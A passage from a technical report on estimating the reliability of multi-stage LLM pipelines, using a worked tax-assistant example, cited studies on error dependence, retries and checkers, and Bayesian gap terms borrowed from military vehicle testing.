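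All of these studies repeat one task, while a pipeline's stages do different tasks on the same input. Extraction may fail on a folder because of a blurred scan, yet the same folder may be easy for a computation stage that receives the correct amounts, so applying the 0.906 value to the tax assistant would be wrong.

### Earlier errors in the context

When later calls can read earlier answers, an error may raise the chance of further errors. The clearest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which models kept a running total by looking up the number for a given word at each turn and adding it. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was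 already wrong.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Because Sinha and colleagues chose the errors themselves, neither difficult questions nor gaps in knowledge can explain the fall. Larger models did better with a long, error-free history, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were the exception and stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, deleting the earlier turns helped, but prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

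Like other positive dependence, this effect makes the product rule underestimate the reliability of a series system, because average accuracy at a late step includes runs that have already gone wrong.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied a different kind of persistence. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's earlier answers by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In a second version, a reminder of the true count preceded each message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

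Serval counted every number after the change as wrong. Most would be right under the scoring of Sinha and colleagues, because the model correctly added one to the previous number. The same distinction applies in a pipeline, where a stage may become less reliable after an error or may work properly on a wrong input.

Context can also affect one part of a task without affecting another. When Serval placed irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, but how often the model mishandled the record itself did not clearly change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without irrelevant context. For each of the eight models tested, the context affected a fairly consistent set of questions, but these sets were nearly unrelated across models. So distracting text, unlike a blurred invoice, seems to cause trouble on different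 inputs for different models.

Records of real agent runs show much stronger links between errors, but they don't separate the causes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs by agents based on several leading models. In the software and computer-use tasks, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

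Differences in task difficulty alone could produce such a ratio. Suppose that every step fails half the time in 10% of runs and 1% of the time in the rest, with no step affecting another. The chance of an error is then 42.5% after a wrong step and 3.6% after a correct one, a ratio of nearly 12. Rahman and colleagues did not compare repeated attempts at the same task in this calculation, so it is impossible to tell from their ratio how much of the effect is due to errors propagating between steps.

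*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) followed individual errors through 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. This is good evidence that errors persist, but because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often a run succeeds after an early error.

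### Prompts that do not interact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that might seem to support the product rule for pipelines with a shared model. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, they tested whether the best prompt for one agent depends on the other agent's prompt. In their pipelines, agent A processed a question and agent B used A's response to write the final answer. They wrote ten prompts for each agent and tried all 100 combinations on 30 examples. They repeated this for three tasks and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Lite, for a total of 18,000 evaluations.

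Zhang and colleagues then used analysis of variance to divide the variation in scores among its sources. If the prompts interacted, some pairs would do better or worse than the two prompts' separate effects suggest. Interaction accounted for between 0.18% and 2.15% of the variation, no more than random noise would produce. Choosing each agent's best prompt separately came within 3.3 points of the best pair on the grid. They conclude that teams can tune the prompts in such a pipeline one at a time.

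This doesn't show that the agents fail independently. If both agents succeeded on every easy question and failed on every hard one, whatever their prompts, changing the prompts would have no effect. There would then be no interaction, yet the agents would always fail on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues scored only the final answer, so we can't tell from their data whether A and B tend to fail on the same questions. Question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91% of the total variation. It was the largest source in four of the six conditions and a substantial one in the other two, which is at least compatible with strong shared difficulty.

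Even when agents fail independently, their prompts can have a small interaction. If better prompts raise each agent's success rate from 0.8 to 0.9 and the pipeline needs both agents to succeed, its success rate rises from 0.64 to 0.72 with one better prompt and to 0.81 with two. The first improvement adds eight percentage points and the second adds nine. An interaction that small would be hard to find in the experiment, where neither agent's choice of prompt explained more than 0.8% of the variation.

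Zhang and colleagues also expect interactions to be more likely in pipelines with feedback loops, shared memory, three or more agents, or structured data passed between agents. The tax assistant has three stages and passes structured data between them, so even their conclusion about prompts may not apply to it.

### The likely size of the effect in a pipeline

For a pipeline like the tax assistant, these measurements favor a positive correlation between stages over a negative one, but they don't establish its size. Unrelated questions give values near zero, and repeated calls on one question give values up to about 0.9. Values for different tasks on the same folder should fall between these. If both of the assistant's correlations were 0.089, as in the mathematics chains, its success rate would be 0.800, between the product rule's 0.787 and the 0.832 calculated earlier for correlations of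 0.3.

The direct measurements of dependence between steps come from models with 8, 9 and 32 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, but only on a short question-answering task, and they don't report the correlation between steps for that task. Sinha and colleagues tested larger models, but on simple arithmetic. None of these experiments measures joint failures in a fixed pipeline whose stages do different work on the same documents, either with a leading reasoning model or with a different model at each stage.

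A team can fill part of this gap with little extra work by using the same folders for all its stage tests. The tester prepares a correct input for every stage from each of 200 folders, then counts the folders on which two stages both fail. If extraction fails on 10 folders and computation on 20, both should fail on about one folder if their failures are independent, and on about five if the correlation is 0.3. A correlation of 0.089 would give about two, which is too close to one to distinguish reliably with 200 folders.

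Running the computation stage again with a different model helps separate the causes. If the overlap shrinks even though the second model fails about as often, the likely cause is a knowledge gap in the first model. If the overlap stays, the folders may be difficult, or both models may lack the same knowledge. These tests don't capture the effects of shared context, because every stage starts from a clean, correct input. To measure those effects, the team needs logs from full runs in which someone has graded each stage.

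## Why stage scores may not hold inside the pipeline

If each stage keeps its tested success rate, dependence between stages can't lower the tax assistant's success rate below 0.77. If the true rate is near the observed 0.60, at least one stage must do worse in the pipeline than in its own test. The product rule can also underestimate the success rate, because a run can still succeed after a stage fails if a retry or a later stage repairs the mistake.

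### Correct outputs in an unfamiliar form

The product rule already counts the runs that fail because the extraction is wrong. In a series system, the additional failures come from extractions that are correct but look different from the tester's lists.

Suppose the model often adds subtotals to its list of amounts. Every fact in the list is right, but the computation stage sometimes counts the subtotals as extra sales. The 200 computation tests included only a few lists of this kind:

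| Form of the list | Tests | Passed | Share passed | Share of correct extractions in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 180 | 171 | 0.95 | 50% |
| With subtotals | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | |

The score of 0.90 is a fair average for the tester's mix of lists. In the pipeline, where half of the correct extractions have subtotals, the stage succeeds 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70% of the time. The success rate for the whole assistant is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.612, which would explain nearly all of the shortfall. Reweighting the two rows to match the pipeline gives the right answer, but the team can only do this if it knows that subtotals matter. The team also needs to test more lists with subtotals, because 9 passes in 20 are compatible with any rate from about 0.26 to 0.66.

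In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point by analysing a procedure that solves a task in steps, keeps each result that passes a check, and builds the next step on it. Their guarantee for the whole task multiplies lower limits on each step's success, and each limit must hold for every correct result that the earlier steps can produce. A limit "averaged over standalone inputs" need not hold for those results. In the tax example, the 90% average holds for the test lists but not in the pipeline. A 45% limit would be safe for both kinds of list but of little use to a client.

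They also had models solve pairs of unrelated mathematics problems in sequence. Across four DeepSeek models, success on the second problem averaged 36.2% when the prompt left out the first problem, 57.2% when it included the first answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The extra information should not have helped, because the second problem doesn't depend on the first. The three prompts also gave different instructions, so we can't tell which difference mattered, but changing the prompt raised the same models' scores on the same problems by about 21 percentage points. In Lin and colleagues' chains of unrelated questions, by contrast, putting the questions in one conversation changed accuracy by only about one point. A team therefore can't rely on a standard correction from the literature and has to measure the effect in its own pipeline.

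### Format checks and health checks

Many pipelines automatically check that each stage's output has the right format, but a stage can produce correctly formatted output from poor input. Rahman (2026) tested this in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* by deliberately damaging the evidence. The experiment used 60 cases derived from consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. Each case had four versions, and for each version the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it, and handled any escalation. Of the resulting 720 calls, 713 produced usable records.

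| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Successes among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 85 of 85 |
| Compressed, with details lost | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0 of 142 |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0 of 108 |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0 of 135 |

A team that monitored only the format would have thought that damaging the evidence improved the pipeline. The increase in valid formats is clear for compressed and conflicting evidence but could be chance for missing parts. Only about half of the outputs from the clean versions had a valid format, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

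The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Rahman counted an output as successful only if its format was valid and the model itself gave a positive judgement of validity. A model that correctly reported inadequate evidence would therefore score zero, so the table can't show how many decisions were wrong. All 141 validly formatted audits of degraded evidence flagged the damage, yet none of the 112 valid escalation outputs recorded a recovery. As Rahman points out, a stage that detects a problem may lack the evidence or authority to fix it. Rahman also ran the experiment only once, with one model.

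In *Compound AI System Reliability*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a working retrieval pipeline whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 combines precision (how much of what the system returns is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it returns). Someone had rebuilt the search index, which changed the scaling of the numerical vectors that the system uses to match documents to questions. The retriever then passed irrelevant documents to the model, which wrote confident wrong answers from them. Nobody noticed for 11 days, during which every component's health check passed.

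Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components, not within them. Their case supports a narrower claim, because the health checks they describe tracked response times and error rates, not whether outputs were correct. A stage test of the retriever after the rebuild would probably have exposed the irrelevant documents, but a stage test of the answer-writing model would not have, because the tester would have given it relevant ones. The rebuild also made earlier retriever scores obsolete, although nobody had changed the language model or its prompt.

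### Retries, checkers and later repairs

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver lists the moves that rearrange a set of blocks into a required pattern. GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of the problems. When a conventional program checked each plan and returned any errors to GPT-4 for another attempt, 88 of the final plans were valid. For a system that contains this loop, using 0.40 in the product rule would give less than half the correct figure.

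*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses the example to separate the model's reliability as a planner (0.40) from the loop's performance (0.88). To predict how often the whole system succeeds, a team should treat the loop as one stage and test it with retries switched on. To decide whether a different model would plan better, the team needs the model's reliability as a planner, so it must record each plan before any other component acts on it.

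The retries helped less than independent attempts would have. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.95% of the problems, yet 12 of the 100 remained unsolved. The quality of the checker also mattered. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, only 55 of the final plans were valid. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that self-checking often did worse than a single guess on three kinds of reasoning task, while a sound external checker improved results. These error rates come from older models, so a team should measure its own checker's rates instead of reusing them.

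Liu and colleagues give a formula for what retries can achieve. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the chance that an accepted result is wrong. If attempts at the same input are independent, up to R attempts produce a correct accepted result with probability

(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α).

More attempts reduce ρᴿ but don't change α. Suppose a checker for the tax computation accepts 98% of correct figures and 20% of wrong ones. It then accepts 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 90.2% of attempts and rejects the other 9.8% (ρ = 0.098). Of the figures it accepts, 2.2% are wrong (α = 0.02/0.902 = 0.022). Three attempts raise the stage's success rate from 0.90 to 0.977, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.978. The whole assistant's success rate would be 0.95 × 0.977 × 0.92 = 0.854 with three attempts, compared with 0.787 with one. But if the stage always fails on the same tenth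 of the folders, its success rate stays at 0.90 regardless of the number of attempts.

Repairs by a later stage are harder to fit into the product rule, because the system can then succeed even when an earlier stage fails. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) recorded the answers that a planner, an executor and a critic gave to multiple-choice questions. On a set of 263 exam questions, GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time as planner, which is the most a series system could have achieved. When it filled all three roles, the final answer was right 77% of the time. The later agents could repair a bad answer because they saw the original question. If the tax assistant's writing stage receives only the tax figure, it cannot detect that the extraction stage misread an invoice.

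Repair raises the success rate, so it can hide a shortfall but can't explain the one the assistant shows. Suppose subtotals lower the assistant's rate to 0.612, and a final reviewer repairs 45% of the wrong filings without damaging any right ones. The assistant then succeeds 0.612 + 0.388 × 0.45 = 78.7% of the time, which is the rate the product rule predicts. The full runs would appear to confirm the stage scores, and the team would discover the error only when it removed the reviewer or changed the folders.

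### Finding the stage at fault

The team can start with existing logs of full runs and mark each stage's output given the input it received. In the earlier log review, extraction was right in 18 of the 20 runs. Computation was wrong in three of those 18, and three more had a fault in either computation or writing. Suppose an accountant checks the tax figures in the three unclear runs and finds two of the three wrong. Computation then succeeded in 13 of 18 runs, compared with 180 of 200 stage tests. If its true rate in the pipeline were 0.90, a result this low would occur only about 3% of the time. Writing succeeded in 12 of those 13 runs, which matches its test score of 0.92.

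A stage's score on logged inputs applies only to the pipeline that produced those inputs. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) gives an invented example with two modules that write literature reviews. Module A scores 0.16 in its pipeline and module B scores 0.20 in its own, but the retriever in B's pipeline finds twice as many of the required papers. When both modules receive half of the required papers, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.25. A team that chose its writing module by pipeline score would pick B, the worse module, and running more tasks would not correct the mistake.

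The logs also can't show why computation does badly. The model's layout may confuse it, or the clients' folders may simply contain harder calculations than the stage tests. To tell these apart, the team can replace the extraction with a correct one and run the later stages again on the same folders. It should do this in two ways. One version keeps the model's layout, subtotals included, and corrects only the wrong facts. The other sets out the same facts as in the stage tests. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of success rates for the whole assistant:

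| What the computation stage receives | Stage scores hold, and the 20 runs were unlucky | The layout lowers computation to 0.70 | Harder folders lower computation to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's extraction | 0.787 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| The same, with errors corrected | 0.828 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| The same facts, set out as in the stage tests | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.644 |

The difference between the first two rows is the drop in score from extraction errors, and the difference between the last two is the drop from the layout. If the layout causes the problem, changing the extraction prompt may be enough. If the folders are harder, the team needs a better computation stage and more realistic tests.

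Twenty runs of each kind are too few to distinguish 0.644 from 0.828. A team would need almost 90 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stopping after the computation stage and scoring the tax figure takes fewer runs, because about 60 folders of each kind are enough to distinguish 0.70 from 0.90. Using the same folders for both versions usually reduces the number further.

Longer pipelines need a series of replacements. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) studies agents that write notes to memory and retrieve them later. It first replaces the retrieval step with a perfect one, then gives the agent the correct context directly, and uses the changes in accuracy to identify the faulty stage. *DRILS* (2026), which describes a system for tracing the effects of changed software requirements, evaluates the last component first and works backwards, varying the inputs to each component.

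Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) made replacements of this kind in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. Coding agents wrote the software for a seven-stage analysis of fruit-fly videos. The scores below are for the final stage, a statistical comparison, and are averaged over three trials. A score of 1 is a pass.

| Condition | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
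|---|---|---|
| Final stage tested alone | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Full pipeline | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Full pipeline, first stage's output replaced | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Full pipeline, all earlier outputs replaced | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The first stage, which tracks the flies' bodies, had failed in every trial, but replacing its output alone made almost no difference because faults in other stages still spoiled the result. Replacing one stage at a time can make a serious fault look harmless when other stages are also faulty. For this reason, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* treats the changes in accuracy as a sign of which stage is probably at fault, "not as an exact causal decomposition".

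Some stages of the fly pipeline scored lower when an agent did the whole pipeline, for reasons that correct inputs would not fix. Claude Code's average score for tracking points on the flies' bodies fell from 1.38 when it did that stage alone to 0.70 in the full pipeline, although the grading of that stage didn't depend on earlier outputs. When Claude Code had the whole job at once, it trained its models for less time, and both agents made formatting errors that they had avoided on single stages. A stage test for such an agent should include the full job's instructions and workload, because a short, separate assignment is easier.

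## Letting full runs correct the stage-based estimate

Replacing stage outputs shows where a pipeline goes wrong, but it takes many extra runs. A team that has only the totals can still use its full runs to correct the stage-based estimate. In the series model, this correction is small because the model treats the product rule as certain. The tax assistant's 12 passes in 20 runs moved the estimate only from 0.78 to 0.76. Full runs would have more influence if the model included a parameter for the difference between stage-level and full-system performance.

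### Checking the prediction first

A predictive check compares the real results with results simulated from the model. For the tax assistant, the analyst simulates sets of 20 full runs from the stage-test posteriors as before, but records every count of passes instead of keeping only those equal to 12. The share of counts at or below 12 shows how surprising the real result is.

This chance is 4.6% if the true rate is exactly 0.787, as assumed earlier, but about 7% after allowing for uncertainty in the stage rates. Simulating from the combined posterior would give about 9%, because the 12 passes have already moved that posterior closer to the observed pass rate. The simulation should therefore use only the stage tests.

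With so few runs, the check misses moderate errors. Suppose the team raises an alarm whenever the assistant passes 12 or fewer runs:

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.787 (the prediction is right) | 5% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 23% |
| 0.65 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.50 | 87% |

If the true rate is 0.70, the prediction is nearly nine points too high, yet the check misses the error more than three times out of four. Over 20 runs, an error of that size amounts to fewer than two passes, and chance alone typically moves the count by about two. The team would need about 150 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

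Passing the check is therefore weak evidence for the product rule. It would also be odd to trust the stage tests fully after 13 passes but discard them after 12, a difference of one filing.

A check can also cover features other than the total. In *Estimating System Reliability from Heterogeneous Data*, Browning, Freeman and colleagues (2015) simulated five missions of a self-propelled howitzer, which drives, shoots and idles in varying proportions. They fitted a model with one failure rate for everything and compared missions simulated from it with the data. The comparison showed that failure rates differed between missions and between activities. But a model that allowed for both differences scored worse than the simpler ones on a measure that penalizes extra parameters. Five missions were enough to show that the single-rate model was wrong, but too few to support the most detailed one.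 A team with 20 full runs is in a similar position and can probably add one extra parameter.

### The gap term

Let P be the product of the stage rates and R the true success rate in full runs. The gap term δ is the difference between them on the logit scale:

logit R = logit P + δ, with δ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The logit scale keeps R between 0 and 1 whatever the value of δ. A negative δ means the system does worse than its stage scores predict, and a positive δ means it does better, perhaps because later stages repair mistakes. The parameter τ measures how large these gaps usually are. When τ = 0, the model reduces to the series model. If P is 0.787 and τ is 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that R lies between 0.69 and 0.86. If τ is 1, that range widens to between 0.58 and 0.91.

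For a given τ, a normal approximation gives the combined estimate by hand. For the tax assistant it takes four steps:

1. The stage tests give logit 0.787 = 1.30. Dividing the standard error of the product, 0.028, by 0.787 × 0.213 converts it to the logit scale, where the variance is 0.028.
2. The gap adds τ² to that variance, because the stage tests predict R only up to a gap of unknown size.
3. The full runs give logit 0.60 = 0.41, with a variance of 1/(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.208.
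4. The estimate is the average of the two logits, each weighted by one over its variance.

With τ = 0.5, the weights are 1/0.278 = 3.6 for the stage tests and 1/0.208 = 4.8 for the full runs, so

logit R ≈ (3.6 × 1.30 + 4.8 × 0.41)/8.4 = 0.79,

which corresponds to a success rate of 0.69. Other values of τ give very different answers:

| τ | Share of the weight on stage tests | Estimate of R | 95% interval |
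|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.81 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.79 |

As τ grows, the estimate approaches the 0.60 from the full runs alone, and its interval becomes almost as wide as the interval from those runs alone. More stage tests would reduce the 0.028 but not τ², so τ² limits how many full runs stage tests can replace.

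The approximation breaks down when nearly all the runs pass or nearly all fail. After 20 passes in 20 runs, the observed logit is infinite. MCMC avoids the problem by using the binomial likelihoods directly, and the gap term adds only one more parameter to sample.

The gap term corrects the estimate without explaining the shortfall. With τ = 0.5, the posterior probability that δ is negative is 91%, but the cause could be dependence between the stages, an unfamiliar layout or harder folders. Graded logs allow a separate gap for each stage. In the earlier log review, extraction succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, computation in 13 of the remaining 18 and writing in 12 of the remaining 13. If each stage has its own gap with τ = 0.5, the estimate for computation in the pipeline falls from 0.90 to 0.82, while the estimates for the other two stages barely change. The estimate for the whole assistant is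 then 0.71, close to the 0.69 from the single gap, and the team also knows which stage to examine.

### Why one system cannot reveal τ

The tax assistant's own results are little help in estimating τ, because they hardly favor any value in the table over the others. The observed shortfall is most probable when τ = 0.76, but it is still more than half as probable when τ = 0 and about two-thirds as probable when τ = 2.

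More full runs wouldn't solve this. If the team ran the assistant a million times and learned its gap exactly, it would know R and no longer need τ for this system, but it would have seen only one draw from the distribution whose spread τ describes. A 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the size of that gap. The team would still need another source for τ when it built its next pipeline.

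Without data from other systems, τ has to come from a prior. A half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) with scale 0.5 is one reasonable choice, since it puts 95% of the probability below 1. Because this choice strongly affects the estimate, the team should report the estimate for several values of τ.

### Learning the gap from other systems

Earlier versions of the pipeline, or similar pipelines, can provide better evidence if someone has tested them at both levels. For stage i of system j, with xᵢⱼ passes in nᵢⱼ stage tests and yⱼ passes in Nⱼ full runs, the model is

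xᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

yⱼ ~ Binomial(Nⱼ, Rⱼ)

logit Rⱼ = logit(product of pᵢⱼ over the stages) + δⱼ

δⱼ ~ Normal(m, τ²).

This applies partial pooling to gaps instead of stage rates. The new parameter m is the average gap. With a single system, there was no reason to expect a gap in one direction, so the average gap was set at zero. Data from several systems, however, can show that stage tests are usually too optimistic.

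Suppose the team has five earlier document pipelines, each with 200 tests per stage and 100 full runs. The numbers are made up.

| Pipeline | Predicted by the product rule | Observed in full runs | Gap on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.74 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.71 | −1.10 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The gaps average −0.53 and have a variance of 0.17. About 0.08 of that variance is random error in the tests, which leaves 0.09 for τ², so τ is about 0.3. With these values, and allowing for the uncertainty in m, the estimate for the tax assistant is 0.65, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.77. The assistant's 20 full runs alone give a wider interval of 0.38 to 0.78.

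The gain is smaller than it looks, because the calculation treats τ as known. With only five gaps, a 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 1.15. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of τ and gives a wider interval for the assistant. The earlier pipelines also need many full runs. With 20 runs each, random error would add about 0.24 to the variance of the gaps and hide any real spread of the size found here.

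As with stage rates, pooling makes sense only if the systems are exchangeable, which here requires similar tests as well as similar pipelines. If the testers used clean, invented inputs for one pipeline and logged inputs for another, the two gaps measure different things. Retries can also make gaps hard to compare, because a pipeline that retries failed steps may succeed more often than its stage scores predict. If the team knows of such a difference, it can give each group its own m or leave out the system that differs.

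Versions of a single pipeline also provide less evidence than the same number of separately designed pipelines, since they often share a model, test folders and a marking scheme. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point about chains of AI evaluation results in general: "Twenty outputs from one build aren't twenty systems". If pipelines A to E were five versions of one design, τ would describe the variation among those versions, and the variation between designs could be much larger.

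Few teams keep the records this model needs. The National Academies recommended archiving defence test data so that evaluators can use what they learn about one system when they test later ones. For an AI team, the equivalent would be a table with one row per released version, listing the stage scores, the full-run results and how the testers made the stage inputs.

### Combining phases of military vehicle tests

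In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, US defence analysts Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues fitted a closely related model to test data from the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles built on a common chassis. The army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that stop a vehicle from starting or continuing its mission. In developmental tests, under more controlled conditions, the vehicles had 131 aborts in 192,793 miles. In operational tests, with soldiers driving under realistic conditions, they had 68 aborts in 66,749 miles. Both phases tested whole vehicles, so the study concerns a gap between test conditions rather than between components and a system.

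The standard defence analysis used only the operational tests and treated each type of vehicle separately. Dickinson and colleagues instead gave each type its own typical distance between aborts, drawn from a common distribution. They then multiplied these distances by a single factor to convert them from developmental to operational conditions. The factor plays the same role as the average gap m, but they assumed it was the same for every type, which amounts to setting τ to zero.

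They estimated the factor at 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.26. The average distances between aborts under operational conditions changed as follows:

| Vehicle | Operational aborts | Miles between aborts: operational tests only | Miles between aborts: both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Reconnaissance vehicle | 2 | 2,687 (743 to 22,187) | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) |
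| Medical evacuation vehicle | 0 | no estimate | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad vehicle | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |

For vehicles with few aborts, the combined analysis is clearly better. Dickinson and colleagues point out that the 8,494-mile figure for the commander's vehicle was not credible, because none of these vehicles had driven more than about 2,000 miles in the operational tests and the developmental tests had suggested about 2,200 miles between aborts. The medical evacuation vehicle had no aborts and no developmental tests, so its estimate comes almost entirely from data on the other vehicle types.

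The last two rows are more troubling. The infantry carrier had by far the most operational data, yet the combined analysis moved its estimate from below the army's requirement to above it. The estimate for the engineer vehicle doubled. Three vehicle types account for 60 of the 68 operational aborts, and each averaged only 40% to 54% as many miles per abort in operational tests as in developmental tests, a much larger drop than a common factor of 0.83 implies.

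The difference probably comes from the assumed failure curve, in which the failure rate falls as a vehicle drives further without an abort. Short operational tests would then show more aborts per mile even under the same conditions, so the model explains part of the decline by the length of the tests instead of their conditions. If the failure rate is assumed to be constant, the mileage totals give a common factor of about 0.63, with an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.86. The estimated gap therefore depends on the choice of failure curve, even though the two seem unrelated.

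Dickinson and colleagues mention that reliability typically falls by 20% to 50% when a vehicle programme moves to operational tests, which implies a factor between 0.5 and 0.8. Evidence like this from other systems can inform a gap term, but they left it out and used a vague prior so that the Bayesian results would be comparable with a conventional analysis.

*Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, a shorter account of the same work by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, uses a factor that must lie between 0 and 1, so operational conditions can only reduce reliability. It also analyses an invented family of four vehicles that engineers repair between three test phases. The model assumes that reliability improves after each repair period, and its estimates rise for all four vehicles, but separate analyses of each vehicle and phase show improvement for only two. Fronczyk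 and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption makes the results more definite and recommend testing how much it matters. A gap term restricted to one sign carries the same risk, because it guarantees a finding in that direction.

Other models account for differences in both the level and the realism of tests. In 2005, Reese, Hamada and Robinson proposed one for pass-or-fail data from components and whole systems, in which some tests may be harsher than real use. There is still no standard method for combining different tests. Wilson and Fronczyk list this as an open research problem and advise choosing models simple enough to be distinguished using the data.

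### Other ways to model the difference

The gap term is only one of several possible additions to the series model. They differ in which way they can move the estimate for a series system and in the data they need:

| Addition | Effect compared with the product rule | Data that can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap term | Up or down | Several systems tested at both levels |
| Random effect for each task | Up | The same tasks tested at several stages |
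| Interface stage | Down | Full runs with graded stages |
| Common-cause term | Up if stage tests include the shared cause, down if only full runs do | Records of joint failures |
| Almost-series model | Up or down | Full runs with graded stages |
| Copula linking the rates | Up or down | Stages tested under both conditions |

A random effect for each folder represents shared difficulty. The logit of stage i's success rate on folder j is αᵢ + uⱼ, where αᵢ describes the stage and uⱼ describes how easy the folder is. All three stages share the same uⱼ, which varies between folders with standard deviation σ. As with the simple and complicated folders, the analyst multiplies the stage rates for each folder and then averages the products. If σ = 1 and the tax assistant's average stage rates stay at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, its overall success rate is 0.80 instead of 0.787.

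Like other positive dependence, shared difficulty can't explain the shortfall. To estimate σ, the team has to test several stages on the same folders.

A shared effect that raises the estimate matters more when success would be dangerous. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a harmful task. In one example, a hidden factor determines at the start whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If the factor is favorable 5% of the time, tests of two separate milestones would each show a 5% success rate. The product rule then predicts that the agent passes both 0.25% of the time, but the true figure is 5%.

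An interface stage represents failures that occur between stages, such as when one stage outputs a list in a layout that the next stage misreads. The overall success rate becomes p₁p₂p₃h, where h is the probability that no such failure occurs. Since h can't exceed 1, it can only lower the estimate, and its prior should be chosen carefully. A uniform prior treats interface failures in half of all runs as just as plausible as none. For the tax assistant, it gives an estimate of about 0.59, the same as if the team had never run the stage tests. A Beta(9, 1) prior, with a mean of 0.9, gives about 0.68.

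Common-cause terms come from nuclear safety, where one flood or faulty repair can disable several backup pumps together. The usual version is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and a fifth of each checker's misses are shared, both miss the same error 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses are independent.

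In a series system, the effect of a shared cause depends on which tests include it. If 3% of folders make all of the tax assistant's stages fail, and the stage scores already include these failures, the estimated success rate rises from 0.787 to 0.787/0.97², or 0.836. A server outage that affects only long full runs would instead lower the estimate, as an interface stage would. The term also assumes that the shared cause makes every stage fail, whereas a random effect lets a difficult folder make some failures more likely without making them certain.

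Graves, Anderson-Cook and Hamada (2010), in *Reliability Models for Almost-Series and Almost-Parallel Systems*, consider systems that only approximately follow the assumed structure. A simple version for the tax assistant would have two extra parameters: a, the chance that a run fails although every stage would pass its own test, and b, the chance that a run succeeds although some stage would fail its test. Then

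R = P(1 − a) + (1 − P)b.

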